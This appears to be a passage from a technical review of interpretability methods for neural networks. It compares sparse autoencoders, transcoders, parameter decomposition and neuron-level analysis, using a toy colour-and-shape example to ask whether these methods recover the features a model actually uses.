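| Weaken the shape to 0.2 | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 |

Removing the "red square" latent changes the output of both networks, so a researcher studying network A might wrongly conclude that it uses "red square" as a unit. Replacing one of an object's properties with that of another object always produces one of the four original points, where both networks give the same output. Only the last two interventions distinguish the networks, and both create activations that never occur in the data. In a language model, researchers would have to decide how far to trust the model's behaviour on such activations.

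Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They recommend stating what operation the component is supposed to perform, then testing a prediction that distinguishes this explanation from its rivals. Removing the shape is one such test, because an independent colour unit should stay active while a unit for red squares should not. Results from language models are harder to interpret because later components can partly compensate for an intervention, to a degree that varies by input.

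In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identified a more general limit by studying causal abstraction. In this method, researchers map a network's internal states onto the variables of a simpler algorithm and use the algorithm to describe the network. They proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Causal tests therefore need an assumption about how the model encodes information, such as that features are directions.

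Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted that interventions provide some evidence about whether a direction matters, but asked how an intervention would distinguish one of the model's features from a direction that is merely similar to it. They also argued that anyone who uses later layers to find the right features concedes their main claim, which was about methods that treat a layer in isolation. The commenter who had proposed the tests thought that reliable checks would show which methods for finding the model's features work better, even if nobody can find those features directly.

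### Would a translation be enough?

Another commenter questioned whether the distinction matters. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so their combined effect on later layers should equal that of "red". This holds exactly for the four objects. Each composed latent has a strength of 1.41, and its direction has a component of 0.71 along the colour axis, so whichever one is active contributes 1 to $h_1$, the same as a "red" latent would.

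The sum becomes less reliable with more combinations. With ten shapes, a researcher would have to find ten "red" latents, and the total would be wrong for any red object without its own latent. The sum also doesn't show how the model will treat unusual inputs. If an object is clearly red but its shape is ambiguous, with an activation of $(1,0.2)$, network A still outputs 1 but network B outputs only 0.2. Someone who knew only that both networks detect red would not expect B to fail.

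The same commenter argued that a model has no concepts of "red" or "red square" in the human sense, so interpretability is translation. On this view, knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a major achievement, even without knowing exactly how it breaks them down.

Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the model's raw neurons would pass the same test. Unlike an SAE, the neurons describe every activation without error, and any direction is a weighted sum of them. One could therefore say that the neurons also contain the right features, just divided up differently. A decomposition is supposed to identify which combinations the model uses.

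The commenter answered that people can't read concepts off individual neurons, whereas SAEs are meant to make concepts readable. The commenter also doubted that current SAEs capture all of a model's concepts in readable form. Readability is a real advantage, and it is enough for some purposes, such as searching for inputs on a given topic. But the case for SAE latents over neurons then depends heavily on readability, which is weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

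### Readable latents from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random. Such a model has learned nothing, so any readable latents must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE itself. They used models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

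- the ordinary trained model
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that the vectors for tokens kept their trained values
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable representation

Most of the SAEs were TopK with 32 active latents. For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents from examples of when they fired. The language model then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent. Heap and colleagues summarised its accuracy as a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

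For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions were also more similar to each other on measures of reconstruction than either was to the control. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer models.

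Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed in how widely their activity was spread over distinct tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, because many latents responded to just one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to explain, which helps them score well. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

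One of their proposed explanations bears directly on composition. If an input is a sum of sparse parts, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives another sum of sparse parts. For a red square,

$$W(r+s)=Wr+Ws,$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the directions for red and square. A random layer can therefore preserve a compositional code that was already in its input, even though no later layer has learned to use it. So finding separate directions for "red" and "square" in a layer would not show that the model had learned to compute with them.

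The result may be partly specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts are not always rare the way word meanings are, so there is less structure for an SAE to find in the raw input.

### Later replies to the random-network result

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It recommends routinely testing interpretability findings against random networks and other baselines, such as partly trained models or models with only some layers randomised. The rotated directions that Ma, Mei and Sala used are a similar baseline.

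However, the paper considers such tests a low bar. It argues that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same system equally well. For example, networks A and B could both be fully trained and look very different from a random network, but their shared activations would still not determine which features each one uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Working mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they compared fully trained SAEs with baselines whose encoder or decoder was fixed at random, or whose decoder directions had to stay near random starting points. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal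 editing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject (such as the country Paris is in) without altering others.

The causal-editing result is the most striking because it suggests that even a successful intervention is weak evidence that the latents match the model's features. But "random" needs qualifying, because the closest matches came from SAEs whose directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. That leaves plenty of room for learning, since a direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting point. When the decoder was fixed, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the causal-editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another.

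Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor guide to feature recovery, even though the features were not nested or correlated. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

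### Correlation without effect

In a trained model, a latent can track a property that the model clearly needs and still have no visible effect on its output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-block transformers on artificial languages with known grammars, then trained SAEs on the first block's output. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before the items it applies to. To finish an expression correctly, a model must track how many items are still missing, and the trained model produced valid expressions more than 99% of the time.

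One latent fired exactly when a single item was missing. If the model used this latent as its counter, forcing it on should have made the model stop after one more item. Menon and colleagues report results for four unfinished expressions that needed one, two, four and eight more items. The model added the correct number every time, whether they set the latent to zero, to its maximum or to the negative of its maximum.

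They found the same thing in a language with simple English sentences. One latent fired only on adjectives, but fixing it at various values on every token barely changed how often the model produced each part of speech or how many of its sentences were grammatical.

Menon and colleagues concluded that these latents only correlate with the properties. This may be too strong, since they changed only one latent. The model must keep count somehow, and if several latents carry the count, changing one might not alter it. Changing all of them would better test whether the model uses that information. The experiment does show that a latent can match a property the model needs almost perfectly without being a working part of the computation. By contrast, the latent for "short" in the spelling study had a much less obvious connection to the letter S, but switching it off clearly impaired the model's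 spelling.

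## Does looking at the model's computation settle the question?

Networks A and B give an SAE the same activations, although A reads colour and shape separately and B has a unit for each object. Other methods also use information about what the model does with its activations. Some train on the model's output or on several layers, some use gradients, and some split up the weights.

### Training on outputs and on other layers

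An end-to-end SAE has the same structure as an ordinary one, but during training researchers put its reconstruction back into the model, run the remaining layers and penalise any change in the output. Reconstructing directions that later layers don't use therefore no longer reduces the training loss. In the earlier example where ten neurons approximate $x^2$, training would not favour using latents for the nine unused directions.

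Networks A and B output only the colour, so an end-to-end SAE can leave out shape. For A, it needs only a latent along $(1,0)$ with a strength of 1 on red objects. The same latent works for B at a strength of 1.5, because the activation $(1.5,0)$ gives $u_{rs}$ and $u_{rc}$ values of 0.5 each. The SAE could therefore learn "red" from both networks, although B has no unit for red.

The opposite mistake can happen if each network also has a shape output, which is 1 for squares and 0 for circles. A outputs its colour and shape units, and B outputs $u_{rs}+u_{rc}$ and $u_{rs}+u_{bs}$. The table compares two dictionaries for network A. A blue circle needs no latents, because an activation of zero gives the right outputs.

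| Object | Outputs | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 1 | red 1, square 1 | red square 1.41 |
| Red circle | 1, 0 | red 1 | red 1 |
| Blue square | 0, 1 | square 1 | square 1 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | none | none |
| Average L1 | | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Both dictionaries preserve the outputs exactly, so the sparsity penalty determines which one an end-to-end SAE learns. If the SAE has room for a third latent, it should learn "red square", even though A reads colour and shape separately.

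A transcoder uses a small number of active latents to predict a layer's output from its input, so they describe what the layer does, whereas an SAE's latents describe the layer's input. But A and B have the same inputs and outputs for all four objects, so a transcoder trained on these input-output pairs would also learn the same latents for both networks. A cross-layer transcoder differs only in that each latent can write to several later layers.

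A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations at several layers. This helps researchers follow a feature through the model. But if colour and shape are both present at every layer, representing a red square still takes two latents when the crosscoder has separate latents for red and square, and only one when it has a latent for the combination.

In January 2025, a commenter raised this objection with the critics of single-layer methods and described a layer that only rotates a plane in which the data happen to lie on a curve. A transcoder or crosscoder would divide the curve into segments, even though the layer doesn't use the curve. The critics agreed that the plain versions of both methods have problems similar to those of ordinary SAEs, but still considered both a step in the right direction because they use more of the model's structure.

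### What gradients add

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation describes how the output would respond to a small change in that activation. In the $x^2$ example, every gradient is a multiple of the one direction that the next layer reads, so gradients reveal that direction immediately. They also distinguish the two networks. These are the gradients of the colour output:

| Object | Network A | Network B |
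|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Blue square or blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In A, only colour matters for red objects, while in B the effect of a small change in shape depends on the object. Gradients therefore give similar information to the interventions that distinguished the networks earlier, but don't require creating unusual activations.

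Dictionary learning on attributions uses this information. It estimates each latent's contribution to an output $y$ as

$$f_i\,d_i\cdot\nabla y,$$

and looks for a dictionary in which few latents contribute to each output. For a red square in network B, the factored code has two contributing latents and the composed code has one, so the method would correctly choose the composed code. In A, each code has one contributing latent, because "square" has no effect on the colour output. The tie disappears if the method counts connections across all the objects. The colour output then needs one connection from "red" in the factored code, but two in the composed code, from "red square" and "red circle".

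Attributions could therefore answer the question in principle, but in January 2025 one researcher thought that nobody had tried this kind of dictionary learning on larger models. Another had found similar attributions brittle and hard to optimise for sparsity in a project on splitting weights, but cautioned that this might not apply to SAEs. Gradients can also be misleading. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that gradients tend to underestimate the effect of removing something earlier in the model when attention is already fixed almost entirely on one token.

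Researchers could instead look at the weights that connect latents in different layers. If a later latent had a large weight from "red" and none from any shape, that would suggest the model reads colour separately. But these weights would be hard to interpret even if every latent were correct, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Features in superposition share a limited number of dimensions, so two features can have a large weight between them without ever interacting on real text. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

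### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the two critics from January 2025, has worked on three versions of it. Each is meant to express the model's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the model needs for any one input.

*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* was the first version. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, it learns components that add up to the original network and keeps only those with the highest attributions on each example. Each component is as large as the whole network, which makes the method expensive. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* instead splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one pieces,

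$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}.$$

Piece $c$ reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for the current input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. A piece with $g_c=1$ is never scaled down, while pieces with $g_c=0$ must be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination. Another penalty keeps $g_c$ low.

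The "any combination" requirement stops the method from memorising its data. Without it, the method could use a separate component for each input, built to give the right output there and treated as unnecessary everywhere else. This would reproduce the model perfectly while revealing nothing about it. The requirement prevents this because the unnecessary components can also be left switched on, and they would then interfere with one another.

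The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. It adds a penalty on pieces that are needed often, to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical toy network whose layers are 21 neurons wide and contain 64 circuits, with only one circuit active at a time. A single rank-one piece can combine a group of eight circuits, and the earlier penalties do not discourage merging them.

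In toy models whose mechanisms were known, the earlier versions could recover mechanisms that were in superposition, had several dimensions, or did not line up with individual neurons or attention heads. Stochastic decomposition also found the induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a transformer trained on a toy task.

None of these experiments posed the choice between factored and composed features directly, but we can apply the objective to network A. With both outputs in use, A's two units read $(h_1,h_2)$ through the identity matrix, which splits into rank-one pieces in more than one way:

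$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first split has one piece for colour and one for shape. The second has one piece that reads $h_1+h_2$ and one that reads $h_1-h_2$. For a red square, $h_1-h_2=0$, so only the piece that reads $h_1+h_2$ has any effect.

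| Object | Colour and shape pieces needed | Diagonal pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Under both splits, the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, so the objective favours the diagonal pieces. Parameter decomposition can therefore favour combinations in the red-square example, even though it has access to the weights. As with SAEs, this changes if the parts also appear alone. A red object with no shape has the activation $(1,0)$, which needs one piece under the colour and shape split and both pieces under the diagonal split. If the four lone parts are equally common, the colour and shape pieces do better on this count once more than 20% of inputs contain a lone part.

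Larger examples should also favour parts. Suppose colours and shapes all have directions at right angles, and a piece responds to red squares with a strength of 1 and to nothing else. Its responses to the individual parts would have to satisfy

$$v_{red}+v_{square}=1,\quad v_{blue}+v_{circle}=0,\quad v_{red}+v_{circle}=0,\quad v_{blue}+v_{square}=0.$$

This is impossible because the left pair adds up to 1 and the right pair adds up to 0. A piece for one combination would also respond to other objects, and leaving it on would usually disturb the model's computation on them. The diagonal pieces avoid this only because their one extra response, to blue circles, pushes down units that are already off.

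Even when the method produces the wrong split, its pieces are part of the real network. A researcher who examined the diagonal pieces would see that each writes to a colour unit and a shape unit, and that A has no unit for red squares.

### A small language model in 38,912 pieces

The largest language model decomposed with VPD has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices, not counting the token embeddings, into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

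Extra capacity can lead to combinations in SAEs, but VPD doesn't appear to use it to add narrower pieces. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. However, a stable number of VPD pieces could still include combinations.

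Another finding is that, in the second layer, one piece responds to verbs such as "is" and another to the word "it", and together they detect "it" with such a verb. This combination is built from parts, but attention compares something at the current token with something at an earlier one, so the architecture already requires a part for each. Finding separate pieces for two properties of the same token would be more informative.

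VPD also gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders when each method used its standard training objective. When the researchers matched the objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better, although it held up better than transcoders when tested on an objective it had not been trained on.

The decomposition is still far from complete. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Removing the unneeded pieces in various ways raised the loss to between 2.84 and 3.02, losses the original model had reached after 8% to 27% of its training. Some combinations of the pieces marked as unneeded also mattered. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The researchers have no general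 measure of how simple a piece's computation is, so they use rank and frequency as substitutes.

Parameter decomposition is based on the assumption that mechanisms add together in the weights, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes an objection that they might not. The paper also points out that the method has only been applied to models 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models with public SAEs.

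A partial decomposition might be enough to test the red-square question. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version that needs less computation and looks only for the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs. Researchers could apply it to phrases such as "yellow shovel", "red shovel" and "yellow bucket", and check whether the model uses the same mechanisms for "yellow" each time.

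### Back to individual neurons

For networks A and B, a simpler solution than any of these methods is to check which objects activate each unit. Researchers mostly gave up on this approach for language models because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026, several of them argued that giving it up had been a mistake.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. A neuron's job may look like a mixture because it grew during training. One neuron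 first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

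In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but its output suggests that it supplies a part the model reuses in different facts.

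Facts were still spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone who wants to know how the model stores a combination may therefore have to study a group of neurons.

The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the group inneratom-ai, applied the 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 models. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000. Other critics doubt the broader claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. The magazine also reported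 that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally.

These findings weaken one of the main reasons for training dictionaries. A neuron adds a fixed direction, multiplied by a strength, to the activation. A latent does the same in an SAE's reconstruction, but the neuron's direction comes from the model itself. If neurons are also readable and sparse, a learned dictionary has to offer something more. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as SAEs did.

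Trained methods can still be more useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activated them and what they output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

None of these measurements shows whether neurons represent parts or combinations, because a neuron for red squares and a neuron for red both have one main job. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary one property at a time, for example by checking whether a neuron that fires on "yellow shovel" also fires on "yellow bucket". The answer might also differ between layers. Network B's units are composed, but the network adds two of them to produce its colour output, so a layer that read this output would receive colour as a separate feature.

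## Does the approach scale?

The January 2025 comment expressed doubt that the approach would scale. Training SAEs on large models has proved feasible, but widening the dictionary has not produced a complete list of basic features, and perhaps cannot produce one. Software can now find groups of related latents without a manual search, but people still have to work out what most of the groups mean.

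### Large models

Until 2024, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Some latents affected the model's behavior. When the researchers artificially activated a latent for addition while the model read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3.

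Much of the extra width went unused. In the largest SAE, 65% of the 34 million latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. In the smallest SAE, about 2% never fired.

More recent projects cover more layers and models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which it believed to be the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including one with 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The widest Qwen-Scope SAEs have about 128,000 latents, less than 1% of the number in the largest Claude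 SAE.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page suggests using its SAEs to investigate hallucinations, bias and manipulation, and *Qwen-Scope* presents its SAEs as development tools. However, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team behind the release had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

### Feature splitting

A wider SAE has room for features that a narrower one misses, but it also tends to replace one broad latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so not all of the extra width went to splitting.

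Even the largest SAE was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. An SAE with $D$ working latents had about a 50% chance of including a concept that appeared once in every $D$ tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

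The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data. Templeton and colleagues expect the data to grow in proportion to the latents if an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would then mean training about 83 times as many latents on 83 times as much data, which takes roughly 7,000 times as much computation.

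A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The January comment was about this kind of compositional group.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

The new latents in a wider SAE might add information or just repeat what a narrower SAE already represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduces stitching to distinguish these cases. Leask and colleagues insert a latent from the wider SAE into the narrower one and measure the change in reconstruction error. They call the latent novel if the error falls, and a reconstruction latent if the error rises because the narrower SAE already represents the same information.

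Their illustration has three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE has six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a wide SAE has nine, one for each combination. Suppose the six colour and shape directions have unit length and are at right angles, with $b$ for blue and $s$ for square. The narrow SAE reconstructs a blue square exactly as $b+s$. Inserting the wide SAE's "blue square" latent into the narrow SAE adds $b+s$ again, which raises the squared error from 0 to 2.

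To avoid this double counting, Leask and colleagues remove the narrow SAE's overlapping latents. Testing every possible replacement would take too long, so they link latents whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. "Blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", just enough for a link. "Blue" also links to "blue circle" and "blue triangle", which link to "circle" and "triangle", and links like these join all six narrow latents and all nine wide ones into one group. Swapping the whole group keeps the reconstruction exact and lowers L0 from 2 to 1, but uses three more latents.

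The researchers tried this on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Inserting the novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent one reduced the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%. One novel latent responded to "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrower SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error was 0.77 higher than the wider one's on tokens where this latent fired, but only 0.48 higher elsewhere. Narrow SAEs therefore miss some information entirely. The researchers found the same pattern in two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using a similarity threshold of 0.4.

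Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the narrower SAE, as "blue square" would be, which is evidence of combination as well as splitting. The similarity rule might miss other combinations. A latent made from three equal parts at right angles has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so the 0.7 threshold would label it novel even if it added no information.

### Breaking latents into parts

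Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations directly with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. In the example with nine coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six latents could rebuild each direction from one colour and one shape.

A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, trained on the directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, explained 55% of their variance using about four meta-latents per direction. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. The SAE's directions therefore share a lot of structure.

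Many of the decompositions made sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The Android operating system latent broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

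Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, since narrow dictionaries miss information and wide ones contain combinations. They are probably right about these SAEs, but the decompositions don't show which parts GPT-2 uses. Most parts of the Einstein feature would also fit Max Planck, so the model needs other information to tell the two apart. Some of that information could be in the 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE didn't explain. A model could reasonably have a feature for Einstein as well as features for scientists and Germany.

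Wider SAEs were not reliably more useful either. The effect of width on how well a single latent could classify text varied by dataset. In tests, wider SAEs were generally worse at removing one concept without affecting others. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for each task.

### Training against divisible latents

*MetaSAEs* turns this diagnosis into a training method. Its author, Matthew Levinson, trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE for directions that are easy to rebuild. If the meta-SAE rebuilds direction $d_i$ as $\hat d_i$, the penalty is

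$$p_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i-\hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. It is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly and close to 0 for one that it can't rebuild at all. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE.

On layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, the best setting lowered the average firing correlation between pairs of latents by 7.5%. It also raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and replacing the activations with the reconstructions increased the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty made both the error and the correlations worse.

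The interpretability gain was small and uneven, since only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. In one of Levinson's examples, the ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too", while the new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Both scored lower than the original latent, at 0.681 and 0.174 compared with 0.727. In Gemma 2 9B, the method separated edible cookies from browser cookies, though those SAEs had not finished training.

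Separating two meanings of a word is useful, but it differs from separating "blue" from "square". One of the new latents for "too" fires on excess in contexts of regret or bad outcomes, so it may itself be a combination of features.

### Latents spent on curved features

Sparse autoencoders could also use up the latents in a wide dictionary by tiling curved features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether this could leave too few latents for rarer features.

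They treat training as a problem of allocating latents to wherever they reduce the loss most. In their model, the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. The number of features that an SAE with $N$ latents discovers then grows as

$$D(N)\propto\begin{cases}N & \text{if } \alpha<\beta\\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta<\alpha.\end{cases}$$

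With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide would find only about five times as many features.

Even one curved feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which the most common feature was curved and every other feature needed only one latent. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. A rough calculation with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$ gives the same result. Once the curved feature has almost 100 million latents, one more lowers the loss by about $0.05\times(10^8)^{-1.05}\approx2\times10^{-10}$. A latent for the three-millionth feature would lower the loss by about the same amount, because that feature's relative frequency is $(3\times10^6)^{-1.5}\approx2\times10^{-10}$.

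It is unclear whether real SAEs have this problem. Toy SAEs trained on points on a sphere kept improving as latents were added, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. When the points' distance from the centre varied, as it would if the feature were present at different strengths, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider the varying distance more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against severe waste.

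They also estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing rates fall from the most to the least common latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. This estimate may be too high. In their model the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would make $\alpha$ negative and severe waste unlikely. Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B also had few latents with nearly identical directions, whereas heavy tiling should produce many.

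### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs were converging on a complete list of features, training the same SAE twice should give the same list. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same directions and, for every input, nearly the same strengths. They ignore differences in the latents' order and signs.

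They proved that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still describe the same inputs differently. Combined latents are a simple example. Let $r$, $b$, $s$ and $c$ be directions for red, blue, square and circle, all at right angles. Then

$$(r+s)+(b+c)=(r+c)+(b+s).$$

One SAE could reconstruct this activation from its "red square" and "blue circle" latents, while another with the same four latents could use "red circle" and "blue square", so the two would have no active latents in common. With a separate latent for each color and shape, an SAE can reconstruct the activation in only one way.

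Nelson and colleagues also proved that the dictionary and the strengths are both nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low, the latents occur in varied enough mixtures, and the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly at right angles to one another. The four combined latents fail the last condition because any three of them determine the fourth.

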